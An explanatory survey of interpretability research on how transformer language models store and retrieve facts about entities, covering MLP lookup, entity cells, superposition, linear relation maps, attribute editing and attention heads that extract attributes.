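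The Google DeepMind team found that the model assembles the name in layers 0 and 1. Attention heads copy the first name to the position of the surname, and for two-token names the result is close to the sum of one embedding per token. MLP layers 2 to 6 then convert this sum into a vector from which the sport can be read. The researchers tested this with a linear readout built from the weights of an attention head that extracts the sport later in the model. By layer 6, the readout identified the right sport about 90% of the time.

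The readout was only slightly less accurate when the model saw only the name, so the model retrieves the sport even without a question about it. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their average values also reduced accuracy only slightly. With both changes, accuracy was still 85% at layer 6, and it reached 94% when the researchers included more MLP layers.

The MLP layers have to do something that no linear function can. If a neuron adds up the evidence from each token and responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, it must also respond to at least one of Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, since the same four tokens make up both pairs of names. To avoid this, the network needs a logical AND that responds to "Michael" and "Jordan" together but not to either one alone.

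Google DeepMind's experiments contradicted the simplest explanation, that individual neurons each detect a few full names and add every known fact about those people. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers substantially hurt the model's performance, so the layers build on one another's results. The team also removed single neurons and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. The effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated, whereas removing a neuron that supplied every fact should have affected them all. The one moderate correlation was between the year the NBA drafted him and the year of an Olympic Games, possibly because both answers are years.

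The researchers also measured where the AND takes place. For a neuron's activation on different names, they defined

non-linear excess = E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name, Jordan) − E(Michael, other surname) + E(other first name, other surname)

where E is the average activation. The result is 0 if the neuron just adds up the two names, 1 for a perfect AND and −1 for an OR. At the median, the neurons that feed the sport directly to the extracting head accounted for only about 23% of the total. Most of the AND must have happened in earlier neurons.

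A second hypothesis was that the first few MLP layers scramble each name into a nearly unique code and later layers look up that code. A pure scramble would contain no usable information about sports, but a classifier trained on the vectors identified the sport correctly about 50% of the time before any of these MLP layers had run, compared with 33% for guessing, and improved fairly smoothly afterwards. The layers do scramble names to some extent. Their outputs for recombined names like "Michael Duncan" were 60% to 70% of the way to being unrelated to those for the original names, compared with 20% to 40% when the researchers shuffled the weights. The researchers think a weaker version of the hypothesis may be true but find it extremely hard to test.

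A few neurons did have a recognisable role. One in layer 5 responded more strongly to baseball players than to other athletes, and replacing its activation with the average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It also responded to the word "External" in "External Links", so it is not specific to baseball.

Google DeepMind's researchers say they mostly failed in their more ambitious goal of reverse-engineering these layers. "Lookup table" describes what the layers compute, but how they compute it remains unknown. A later paper, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025), constructs MLPs that store chosen facts, whereas the earlier work searched for facts in a trained model.

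### How many layers one fact needs

Hochman and colleagues examined a wider range of facts in newer models, using 2,000 prompts each for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They asked which layers must process the entity before the model can give a particular answer. One example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

They first use an operation called lock to find where this processing can stop. It freezes the vectors at the entity's tokens after a given layer, so all later layers receive these instead of updated versions. The network processes the rest of the prompt as usual. If the model still answers "German" when Merkel's vectors are locked, it did not need to process her name beyond that layer.

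The researchers then use an operation called isolate to test whether the model can skip some of the earlier layers too. This requires a second prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. To test a path of layers 4 and 8, the researchers give layer 4 the original embedding of "Angela Merkel" and pass its output directly to layer 8. The layers in between receive the vectors for Bill Gates. If the answer is still "German", those layers did not need to process Merkel's name.

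The search starts from the embedding and repeatedly makes the longest jump that preserves the answer. In the Merkel example, a jump to layer 5 produced "English", so the search fell back to layer 4, from which it could jump to layer 8. The resulting path is minimal, meaning that removing any of its layers would disrupt the answer. To look for an alternative, the researchers repeat the search and let the path end at any depth.

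| Average or share of prompts | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layer after which the entity needs no more processing | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Steps in the minimal path, counting the embedding | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Prompts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Last layer of the alternative path | 13.93 | 18.06 |

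The two figures of 7.97 for Qwen measure different things and match by coincidence. Both models normally take several layers to retrieve a fact, which fits the gradual lookup in Pythia. Qwen's minimal paths often skip layers, but two-thirds of Llama's use every layer up to the one where they end.

These paths end much earlier than the layers where the attributes rate peaked in GPT-2 XL. The models differ, and the two methods also measure different things. The logit lens counts words that are already in the form the output layer uses, whereas lock tests whether the rest of the model can still find one particular answer.

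The vector at the end of a path is also not always enough. The researchers supplied it to all later layers while giving every earlier layer the vectors for the other entity. Llama then failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In those cases, processing at other tokens must also have depended on information from the entity's earlier layers. The model therefore does not always finish assembling the entity before other tokens start to use it.

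In most of the prompts, the relation comes before the entity, as in the Merkel example, so the paths may show how a model prepares the requested attribute rather than how it gathers many attributes in advance. Hochman and colleagues found no strong effect of word order, but few of their prompts put the entity first.

They also do not know whether the alternative paths are used in ordinary runs. The experiments show only that later layers can retrieve the fact. Where these paths end depends on the intervention. When the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's own earlier representation instead of the one for Gates, the paths ended about three to four layers later on average, although their lengths changed little.

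### Entity cells

In some models, a single early neuron can have a large effect on what the model recalls about an entity. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, call such neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" hypothesis that single neurons in the brain can represent a particular person. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The location of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They scored each neuron by

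score = (mean activation)² / (standard deviation of activation)

after rescaling its activations relative to 399 general prompts. A high score means that the neuron responds strongly and consistently whenever the prompt mentions the entity. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, the top neuron was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of entities.

Some neuron will always rank first, so the ranking alone does not show that entity cells exist. To test the candidates, the researchers multiplied each one's activation by a negative number. At a multiplier of −3, a score for the model's recall of facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 candidates, 131 showed a similarly selective effect. However, a negative multiplier reverses a neuron's output rather than just removing it, and setting the activation to zero might reduce recall less.

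They also tested whether activating an entity's cell could restore facts about it. They replaced the entity's name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of many entities, and activated one entity's cell at that position. On 109 questions that the model could answer when it saw the real name, the correct answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time. The figure was 1.8% with the average vector alone or with a different entity's cell. The researchers chose the best activation strength for each entity separately, which they acknowledge may inflate the result compared with using a fixed strength.

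The cells appear to respond to the entity rather than to its exact spelling. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, "FBI" and its full name shared another, and so did "Paris" written in several scripts. But a cell can respond to more than one entity. Troy and Helen of Troy share a top neuron, as do Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid.

The effects are much weaker in other model families. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the suppression test and how many of those also restored facts when Yona and colleagues activated them.

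| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed activation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

A single trigger is compatible with retrieval spread over many layers. In the activation test, all the later layers still run, so the cell need not store the name of Obama's wife. It may only write a signal that identifies Obama, and later MLP layers may respond by adding facts. Yona and colleagues interpret their results this way, describing the cells as gating access to distributed circuits. Hochman and colleagues found several-step paths, which would be expected if an early signal set off further processing.

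There is less evidence that models generally work like this. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, the two models with measured paths, both have weaker entity cells than Qwen2.5-7B. Hochman and colleagues could decode the entity's full name from the vectors along only 12.9% of minimal paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen3. These results do not suggest that every fact depends on a signal for the entity's identity, though such a signal could exist in a form that their decoding method misses.

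The Pythia experiments are also evidence against a universal trigger. Google DeepMind tested nine facts about Michael Jordan and found that different neurons mattered for different facts. A neuron that gives access to everything about him should matter for all nine. Models may differ in this, perhaps because of their training data. Entity cells might also exist only for very famous entities, since Yona and colleagues tested only popular ones.

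## How one vector can hold many attributes

When GPT-J reads "Colosseum", the vector at that token has to make Italy, Rome, ancient and many other attributes available to later layers. The vector is a list of 4,096 numbers, and no single number has to represent the country. The usual explanation, superposition, is that each attribute corresponds to a direction and the vector is the sum of the directions for all the subject's attributes. Later components then measure how far the vector extends along the relevant direction.

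### A small example

Suppose a model had only three dimensions and used these directions:

Italy = (1, 0, 0)

Rome = (0, 1, 0)

stone = (0, 0, 1)

The Colosseum's vector would be the sum of the Italy, Rome and stone directions, (1, 1, 1). A component reads an attribute by taking the dot product of this vector with the attribute's direction, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The result is 1 for each of the three attributes. Because the directions are perpendicular, the dot product of any two is zero, so the other attributes don't affect the result.

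Three dimensions have room for only three perpendicular directions, so a direction for Spain would have to overlap with at least one of the others. Suppose it is (0, 0.6, 0.8), which also has length 1. The readout for Spain is then

(1, 1, 1) · (0, 0.6, 0.8) = 0 + 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4

Spain scores higher than Italy, even though the sum does not include Spain. Its score comes entirely from its overlaps with Rome and stone, an effect called interference. If Spain's direction were (0, 0.6, −0.8), the overlaps would partly cancel and its score would be −0.2. Whether interference causes an error depends on which attributes are in the sum.

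A readout can also correct for overlap between directions. If Rome's direction were (0.6, 0.8, 0), the Colosseum's vector would be (1.6, 0.8, 1), and its dot product with Italy's direction would be 1.6 instead of 1. Taking the dot product with (1, −0.75, 0) instead gives 1.6 − 0.6 = 1, because this vector is perpendicular to the directions for Rome and stone. This correction can be exact for every attribute only if no direction is a combination of the others, which is impossible when there are more directions than dimensions.

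In a large model with 4,096-dimensional vectors, two random directions typically overlap by about 1/√4096, or 0.016. If a vector combines ten attributes stored along such directions, the interference in any one readout is typically about 0.05, compared with a signal of 1. The model can therefore use many more than 4,096 directions, as long as each vector combines only a few of them. However, learned directions are not random, and those for related attributes such as Italy and Rome may overlap much more.

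### One linear map per relation

If models store attributes in this way, a single linear map should extract the same kind of attribute from any subject's vector. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) tested this for 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J.

Let s be the vector at the last subject token in an early or middle layer, and let o be the last-layer vector from which the model predicts the answer. Many attention and MLP layers lie between the two. The researchers asked whether, for a fixed relation such as "plays the instrument", an affine map could approximate everything these layers do. An affine map is a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector:

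o ≈ β W s + b

The researchers derived this map from the model instead of training it on examples. For one subject, such as Miles Davis, they calculated how much a slight change in each entry of s would change each entry of o. The resulting matrix, called the Jacobian, accurately describes the model's computation for small changes to the Miles Davis vector. W is the average of the Jacobians for eight subjects, and b is the average of o − Ws for the same subjects.

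The factor β corrects for W's systematic underestimate of changes in o. For countries and capitals, moving from one subject's vector to another's changed o about 4.2 times as much as W predicted. For athletes and sports, the ratio was about 2.5. The researchers attribute the underestimate to layer normalisation, which hides changes in a vector's length. They set β to 2.25 for every relation in GPT-J.

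They measured the map's faithfulness, which is how often its top-ranked token matches the full model's. They used only facts that the model recalled correctly, and tested the map on subjects other than the eight used to estimate it.

| Relation | Distinct answers in the data | Faithfulness in GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 24 | 0.92 |
| Country's capital | 24 | 0.88 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 |
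| Person's native language | 30 | 0.65 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 |
| Landmark's country | 91 | 0.36 |
| Company's headquarters | 163 | 0.21 |
| Person's mother | 962 | 0.14 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 |
| Company's CEO | 287 | 0.06 |

Faithfulness exceeded 60% for almost half of the relations. The same method did much worse when applied to the subject's initial embedding, so the map depends on what the early layers add.

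These failures occur even when the model answers correctly. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but no linear method the researchers tried reproduced more than 6% of its answers, so the model must retrieve these names in a more complicated way. The relations with the worst results tend to have names of people or companies as answers. The researchers suggest there may be too many possible names for the model to encode linearly in a single layer.

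Even an easy attribute is readable only in some layers. The map for an athlete's sport worked from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. When the researchers removed the relation words, so that "basketball" directly followed "LeBron James" in the examples, the readout kept improving in later layers. They suggest that the later layers at a name's position discard attributes that don't help predict the next word, which after "LeBron James" is normally something like "plays" rather than a sport.

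### Why some attributes are easier to read

Newer models show the same differences between relations. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the test on OLMo-3-7B and measured a faithfulness of 87.5% for capitals and 7.5% for fathers. They then tried to predict these scores without using the relation.

The researchers gave the model the neutral prompt "France is known for" and averaged the Jacobians for several other countries. Applying the average Jacobian to France's vector yields a ranked list of tokens that the model associates with France. They then looked up where the model's answer for each relation, such as "Paris" for the capital, ranked on this list. Across 28 relations, the answer's typical rank had a correlation of 0.74 with faithfulness. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and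 0.69.

Rohweder and colleagues conclude that a linear map works well when the name already evokes the attribute strongly. The main exceptions are relations with very few or very many possible answers. No first name is "known for" its gender, but a map can still predict gender well because there are only two possible answers. For parents and CEOs, where almost every answer is unique, faithfulness was even lower than expected from the strength of the associations.

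The attributes rate that Geva and colleagues used to track enrichment did not predict faithfulness. In OLMo-3-7B, the correlation was −0.40. A vector can therefore encode many recognisable words about a subject without making the requested attribute easy to read.

Some scores are also misleading. The usual test checks only the first token of an answer, and OLMo's answer began with "University" for 54 of the 91 people whose university the researchers asked about. A map can match that token without identifying the institution. Names can cause errors too. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the top association was a fragment of "whistleblower", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for digital whistleblowing services.

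The researchers also split the map into two parts, a constant b that is the same for every subject and a term βWs that depends on the subject. They tested 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The map for capitals gave the right capital for 12 of them. It also gave the right capital for 12 when the researchers kept its constant but used the subject term from the map for largest cities, and for none when they used the constant alone. For 24 athletes, the map for sports gave the right sport 22 times with its own subject term and 21 times with the subject term from the map for playing positions.

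The constant therefore seems to specify the kind of answer the prompt requires, while the subject term supplies associations with the subject. Adding them can produce an answer that the constant alone does not. This evidence concerns a linear approximation, not individual components of the model, but it shows that the sum of two fairly unspecific parts can identify a fact.

In *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence that these maps are not specific to single relations. They applied the map for each relation to the subjects of every other relation, mainly in GPT-J. Several maps worked for relations they did not come from, with scores above 0.7. For example, the maps for the gender associated with an occupation, with a university degree and with a character trait were partly interchangeable.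 The researchers conclude that the maps extract broad properties, such as "country of X", instead of distinct relations.

This overlap also makes the maps compressible. The 47 matrices contain about 788 million numbers, but a shared structure with fewer than one million, trained on the same facts, gave more accurate answers. On new subjects, however, it did worse than always guessing the most common answer for 13 of the 47 relations.

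A map that reads out "a country associated with this person" may not distinguish between Portugal and Spain for Cristiano Ronaldo. Whether an attribute can be read out linearly also depends on the model, the layer and the wording of the question. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) reports this for properties of whole sentences, such as tense.

### Changing one attribute without the others

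A linear map can also show how to edit an attribute. To make GPT-J answer "guitar" for Miles Davis, Hernandez and colleagues took the output vector o′ for a guitarist, Cat Stevens, and used the map in reverse to calculate the necessary change to the subject's vector:

change in s = W⁻¹ (o′ − o)

In practice, they used an approximate inverse that ignores the weakest directions in W, because an exact inverse would amplify noise. After the edit, the model continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". Such edits succeeded 99% of the time for capitals, 66% for occupations and 31% for CEOs. For almost every relation, the success rate exceeded the map's faithfulness, so even a poor approximation often produced a successful edit.

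These success rates show only that the requested answer changed. If superposition keeps attributes separate, researchers should also be able to change one and leave the rest intact. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) created the *RAVEL* benchmark to test this and applied it to Llama2-7B. RAVEL covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each of its 3,552 cities, it lists the country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

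In one example, the model reads "Paris is in the continent of". The researchers take the part of the vector that they believe encodes the continent and replace it with the corresponding part from "Tokyo is a large city". The model should now answer "Asia". They then make the same replacement while the model reads "People in Paris speak", where the answer should still be French. The benchmark combines the two results:

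Disentangle = (Cause + Iso) / 2

Cause measures how often the target attribute changes as intended, and Iso measures how often the other attributes stay the same. Replacing the whole vector changes every attribute at once, so it does badly on Iso, and it scored only about 40% overall.

The best method learns a small set of directions. During training, it replaces the vector's components along these directions and adjusts the directions until the target attribute changes and the others do not. It scored 60.1% on cities and other entities it had not seen in training, and 65.6% on familiar entities in new prompts. It achieved a high score with as few as 4% of the vector's dimensions. A variant trained only to change the target attribute scored 56.5% and 57.3% on these tests, respectively. Many of the directions that control one attribute therefore also affect others.

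The researchers could separate a city's language from its continent, but not its country from its language or its latitude from its longitude. All five supervised methods they tried had trouble with the same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty lies in the model rather than in any one method. The overlap may be useful, since moving Paris to Japan would normally change the language its people speak, and a model that stores country and language together can use that regularity.

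Separation also improved with depth. For a city's country, Iso rose from about 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, halfway through the network. The experiments covered one model from 2023. They changed only the vector at the last subject token, so an attribute that the model also stores elsewhere could seem harder to change than it is.

### Facts stored in the weights

Superposition describes the subject's vector after the model has assembled it, but not where the facts are stored. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) analyses a model that has random embeddings and stores all the facts in its weights.

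The simplest version is a single matrix that links each input x to an answer f(x):

W = Σ u(f(x)) e(x)ᵀ, summed over all inputs x

Here e(x) is the embedding of the input and u(f(x)) is the output vector of its answer. Each term is a whole matrix that stores one association. Multiplying W by the embedding of an input y gives

W e(y) = u(f(y)) + Σ u(f(x)) (e(x) · e(y)), summed over all x other than y

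The first part is the correct answer, and the rest is interference from the other associations, which is small because random embeddings are nearly perpendicular. This is also superposition, but in the weight matrix rather than the subject's vector.

Tolerating some interference lets the matrix store many more associations. It can store only d associations with perpendicular embeddings of dimension d, but roughly d² with random ones, ignoring logarithmic factors, which is about one for each number in the matrix. An MLP layer has a similar capacity relative to its size.

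Nichani and colleagues then add relations and prove that a one-layer transformer can store every fact about a set of subjects if the size of either its attention layer or its MLP layer grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. When the MLP stores the facts, attention adds the embeddings of the subject and the relation, and the MLP looks up the answer for that sum.

In the version without an MLP, attention maps the subject to the sum of all its attributes and the relation to the sum of all its possible answers. The correct answer is the only token in both sums, so it receives two contributions and every other candidate receives at most one. This is the same overlap between subject attributes and relation attributes as in the Colosseum example. The proof assumes that different relations never share an answer. Without that assumption, a second attribute of the subject could also fit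 the relation, as in the Ronaldo example.

Small transformers trained on random facts could store a number of facts proportional to their total number of parameters. They could also use attention parameters in place of MLP parameters, or vice versa, as the theory predicts.

### Facts stored in the subject's vector

In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) propose a different way to store facts. In their model, training can adjust the embeddings, so each subject's embedding can contain all its attributes. The MLP then only has to select the attribute needed to answer the prompt. They call this geometric storage because the facts are in the arrangement of the embeddings.

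Their Theorem 4.1 concerns N subjects and R relations. Each relation assigns every subject a different answer from the same pool of N attributes. The theorem states that a one-layer transformer can recall every fact with an embedding dimension of

d = 6R log N + 1

where the logarithm is to base 2, and with an MLP whose width is also proportional to R log N. Doubling the number of subjects therefore adds only 6R dimensions. The proof constructs such a transformer explicitly.

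The construction first gives each of N attributes a code made of 6 log₂ N entries, each +1 or −1. With 4,096 attributes, log₂ N is 12, so a code has 72 entries and its dot product with itself is 72. Random codes of this length can be chosen so that the dot product of any two different codes is at most 54, which is low enough to tell them apart.

The subject's embedding is a stack of R codes, one for each relation, followed by a zero. If relation 1 is the country, relation 2 the city and relation 3 the material, the Colosseum's embedding is

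(code for Italy, code for Rome, code for stone, 0)

The embedding for relation j is zero everywhere except in the last entry, which is j. The attention layer adds the two embeddings together. For a question about the city, the result is

(code for Italy, code for Rome, code for stone, 2)

The MLP then has to keep the second code and remove the others. For each block k, it computes a penalty:

p(k) = 2 |k − j|

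The penalty is 0 for the requested block and at least 2 for every other block. The MLP then applies the following function to each entry v of the block:

output = max(v − p, 0) − max(−v − p, 0)

If p is 0, the output equals v, whether v is +1 or −1. If p is 2 or more, both maxima are 0, so the output is 0. Adding up the blocks leaves only the code for Rome.

The stack is a special case of superposition. It is a sum of R vectors, each non-zero in only one block, so attributes for different relations are perpendicular and do not interfere. The MLP contains no facts about the Colosseum and would work equally well for any other subject.

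An attention layer can also make the selection without an MLP. It uses one head for each relation. Each head reads from the subject only if the prompt contains its relation, and it copies only the corresponding block. This version needs a slightly larger embedding, with 6 log R extra dimensions.

Ravfogel and colleagues note that geometric storage needs a similar total number of parameters, but most are now in the embedding table. The model looks up only one row of that table for each token, which can take less compute than running a large MLP.

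### Do trained networks find this solution?

A construction shows only what a network could do. To see what training would produce, the researchers trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects, with between 2 and 16 relations. Some models had trainable embeddings, while a control group kept them frozen at their random starting values, as in the associative-memory account.

With learned embeddings, the models memorised all the facts for every number of relations once the dimension reached 128. With frozen embeddings, 16 relations required a dimension of 512. The theorem's construction would use 1,153 dimensions for the same task, so it shows that a certain size is sufficient but does not give the minimum. (Below the required size, models with learned embeddings mostly confused one attribute of a subject with another.)

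The embedding dimension needed also scaled differently in the two groups. The researchers fixed the number of relations at eight, varied the number of subjects from 128 to 32,768, and searched for the smallest dimension that gave at least 95% accuracy. With learned embeddings, this dimension grew with the logarithm of the number of subjects. With frozen embeddings and an MLP of fixed width, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of subjects. When the MLP could widen along with the embeddings, the dimension grew roughly with the square root of the number of subjects.

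Several further tests support the idea that the learned embeddings contain the facts:

- **Reading.** For each relation, the researchers fitted a linear map from the subject's embedding to its attribute. In models with enough capacity, it was almost always right on subjects that they had left out of the fitting. With frozen embeddings, accuracy was at chance.
- **Swapping.** They used each map in reverse to find the smallest change that would replace one attribute with another. The model usually gave the new answer for that relation and kept its answers for the others.
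- **New facts.** They froze the trained MLP, invented a new set of random facts, and calculated subject embeddings that would encode them. The model answered a substantial share of questions about the new facts without any further training.

The last test is the strongest evidence against storage in the MLP, because an MLP that had memorised the original answers could not produce the new ones. When the researchers repeated the test on models trained with frozen embeddings, accuracy was close to chance.

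These experiments are much simpler than real language. Each subject is a single token, the facts are random, and the network has only one layer. Rohweder and colleagues point out that the two accounts may describe different stages of processing in a pretrained model. Early and middle layers could look up a subject's attributes in their weights and add them to its vector, and later layers could select from that vector as the geometric account describes.

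### Testing pretrained models

Ravfogel and colleagues looked for the same linear structure in five pretrained models from the Qwen, Llama and Phi families, with about 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to predict, from the subject's vector, the row of the unembedding matrix for the answer's first token. They then ranked every token in the vocabulary by how closely its row matched the prediction. No subject appeared in both the training and the test data.

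They report the mean reciprocal rank. An answer ranked first counts as 1, one ranked second as 1/2, one ranked third as 1/3, and so on. The averages at the best layer were:

| Type of subject | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| People | 0.69 |
| Companies | 0.58 |
| Buildings | 0.56 |
| Programming languages | 0.55 |
| Films | 0.44 |

For people, the score was already 0.44 at the initial embeddings, so part of the signal may come from the name itself. A first name often indicates a person's gender, and a surname can suggest a country. The increase to 0.69 fits the gradual enrichment described in earlier work.

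Claude, Anthropic's language model, had compiled the facts for this test, so the researchers repeated it on T-REx, a human-curated dataset that matches Wikipedia text to facts in the Wikidata database. They tested three models and kept only facts that each model knew. At the best layer, the probe ranked the right answer first for 53% to 55% of facts, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. Accuracy again varied widely between relations. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was right for 86% of the languages people spoke but only 35% of their places of birth.

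These results are correlational, since the model may not use what a probe can find. For example, Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital city of England is Oslo", before asking for the capital again. The model ranked the true answer first for only 2% of these prompts. Their linear map, applied to the vector at the last mention of the subject, ranked it first for 54%, so the vector often still contained the true answer in a readable form when the model didn't give it.

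The Miles Davis edits and the replacements in *RAVEL* show that changing a subject's vector can change the answer, but they don't show which component selects the attribute. In the trained one-layer models, the MLP selected it. In a pretrained model, an attention head has to carry the attribute to the final token, and that head may also do part of the selecting.

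## Attention heads that read attributes from the subject

The facts early layers gather at the last subject token have to reach the final token, and only attention can move them there. In the Colosseum prompt, some head has to read from "Colosseum" and write something that favours "Italy" at the position of "of". Researchers disagree about how much the question influences this step. Heads may copy only the attribute relevant to the prompt, or they may copy whatever they specialise in, with the final sum determining the answer.

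### When the subject's information arrives

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to locate the transfer in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. When they blocked the final token from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the non-subject positions, which contain the relation words, lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The final token therefore receives information about the relation before information about the subject.

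The 60% figure partly reflects these models' dependence on whichever token comes first, since that token often belongs to the subject. When the first position was left visible, the drop was at most 40%, but the two peaks still came in the same order. Information about the relation seems to arrive over several layers, because blocking the relation words in a single layer of GPT-2 XL caused no significant change.

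*Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (2025) reports the same late dependence on the subject in Mamba-1 and Mamba-2, which are state-space models rather than transformers. Blocking information from the subject to the final token in their late-intermediate layers also made the correct answer much less likely.

### What the attention layers write

Geva and colleagues suspected that the attribute itself moves from the subject to the final token. To check, they applied the logit lens to the output of each attention layer at the final token. They counted an extraction event when the highest-scoring token matched the answer the model eventually gave. The table shows the share of prompts with an extraction event in at least one layer, with and without knockout.

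| Positions hidden from the final token | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.2% | 76.7% |
| The subject | 30.2% | 27.8% |
| All non-subject positions | 31.5% | 45.6% |
| All except the last subject token and the final token itself | 44.4% | 34.8% |

Attention layers were the main source of these events, but an MLP layer's output ranked the answer first for 31.3% of prompts in GPT-2 XL and 41% in GPT-J.

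At extraction events in GPT-2 XL, the answer ranked about 1,000th on average when the researchers decoded the subject's vector directly, but first in the attention layer's output. The attention layers therefore did more than pass on the subject's top-ranked word, but this doesn't prove that they selected the attribute to suit the question. The subject's vector may store the attribute in a form that the logit lens decodes poorly, and a head's copying matrix may translate it into output form regardless of the question.

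Extraction also depended on enrichment. Giving the attention layers early versions of the subject's vectors instead of the current ones reduced the extraction rate by up to 50%. Doing the same at non-subject positions had a weaker effect, so those vectors seem to be ready much earlier.

### Associations in the heads' weights

Some of these associations are visible in the weights of individual heads. Geva and colleagues combined each head's copying matrix W with the token embeddings:

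G = E W Eᵀ

Each row of E is the embedding of one token. The entry of G for "iPod" and "Apple" is the score the head would give "Apple" if it read the plain embedding of "iPod". For 30.2% of extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head had the answer among its ten highest entries for one of the subject's tokens. One head in GPT-2 XL linked "iPod" to "Apple", and another linked the end of the surname of Barry Zito, a baseball player, to "pitcher".

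In GPT-2 XL, these links came from 150 different heads, mostly in layers 24 to 45. Seven heads each extracted the answer for at least 10% of the prompts, and their strongest links covered hundreds of associations, such as Korea with Seoul. Some of these are word associations rather than facts about an entity. For example, one head linked "Sven" to Swedish, Norwegian and Danish. The method misses any link that depends on what the early layers add, because it uses plain embeddings.

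Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, extended this approach to whole relations. They applied each head's matrix to the first word of known pairs, such as England and London, and scored the head by the share of pairs for which the second word ranked near the top. They compared these scores with the heads' outputs on prompts like "This is a document about England". In Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation was 0.85 for countries and capitals, but below 0.5 for products and their makers. One head often served several relations, especially in smaller models.

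The heads that scored highly for capitals were also needed to answer questions about capitals. Setting their outputs to zero reduced accuracy from 97% to 0%, while removing random heads reduced it only to 95%. Accuracy on unrelated control tasks stayed at about 90%. But the researchers removed up to 150 heads in most models, so this result doesn't identify a single head that holds the capitals.

The document prompt also matters for the dispute about selection. It doesn't ask for a capital, but the heads with high scores for capitals still tended to promote London. They did so at the position of "England" itself, so it is unclear whether they would do the same at the end of a question about something else.

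### Subject heads as ready-made probes

Chughtai and colleagues examined that case in Pythia-2.8b's subject heads, which contribute to the answer mainly from the subject's tokens. To find out what such a head can extract, they assumed that it gives all its attention to the last subject token, and calculated the result:

scores = x(subject) · V · O · U

Here x(subject) is the normalised vector that the head reads at the last subject token, V and O are the head's value and output matrices, and U is the unembedding. The expression is a linear probe that needs no training, because every matrix in it is part of the model. The model performs the same multiplication whenever the head reads from the subject. The Google DeepMind team built its readout for athletes' sports in a similar way.

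The table gives a selection of the top tokens for three heads. A dash means that no meaningful token received more than 1%.

| Subject | L22H17 | L21H9 | L17H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | basketball, NBA | basketball, shooting | USA, Chicago |
| David Beckham | – | soccer, football | London, England |
| Roger Federer | court, serve | tennis | Switzerland, global |
| Stephen Hawking | – | – | England, London |
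| The Colosseum | – | fight | Italy, Rome |
| The Eiffel Tower | – | – | Paris, France, London |

L22H17 produces basketball but no other sport, while L17H2 produces both countries and cities. L17H2 helps to identify Italy as the Colosseum's country, but it also promotes Rome, so something else has to favor Italy over Rome.

L21H9 seems to cover a loose group of topics that includes sport but doesn't correspond to any single relation. It can look like a sports head, but for "Colosseum" it produces "fight" and, less strongly, "boxing". When the researchers recorded the words it promoted most across 10,000 more varied prompts, they found tennis and wrestling, but also beer, guns and stocks.

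A head can also produce attributes that are wrong for the subject. L17H17, which contributes to questions about countries, produces "Jordan" and "Nile" for Michael Jordan, apparently because his surname is also the name of a country. L17H2's top tokens for the Eiffel Tower include "London". These errors matter less if the model adds up the outputs of several heads, since the others are unlikely to produce the same error.

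### Misfiring

Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", at least one subject head still writes a substantial amount of "basketball" at the final token. Chughtai and colleagues call this misfiring. Misfiring explains why irrelevant facts about a subject can rank high in the model's output, as the honour CBE did for the question about Stephen Hawking's university.

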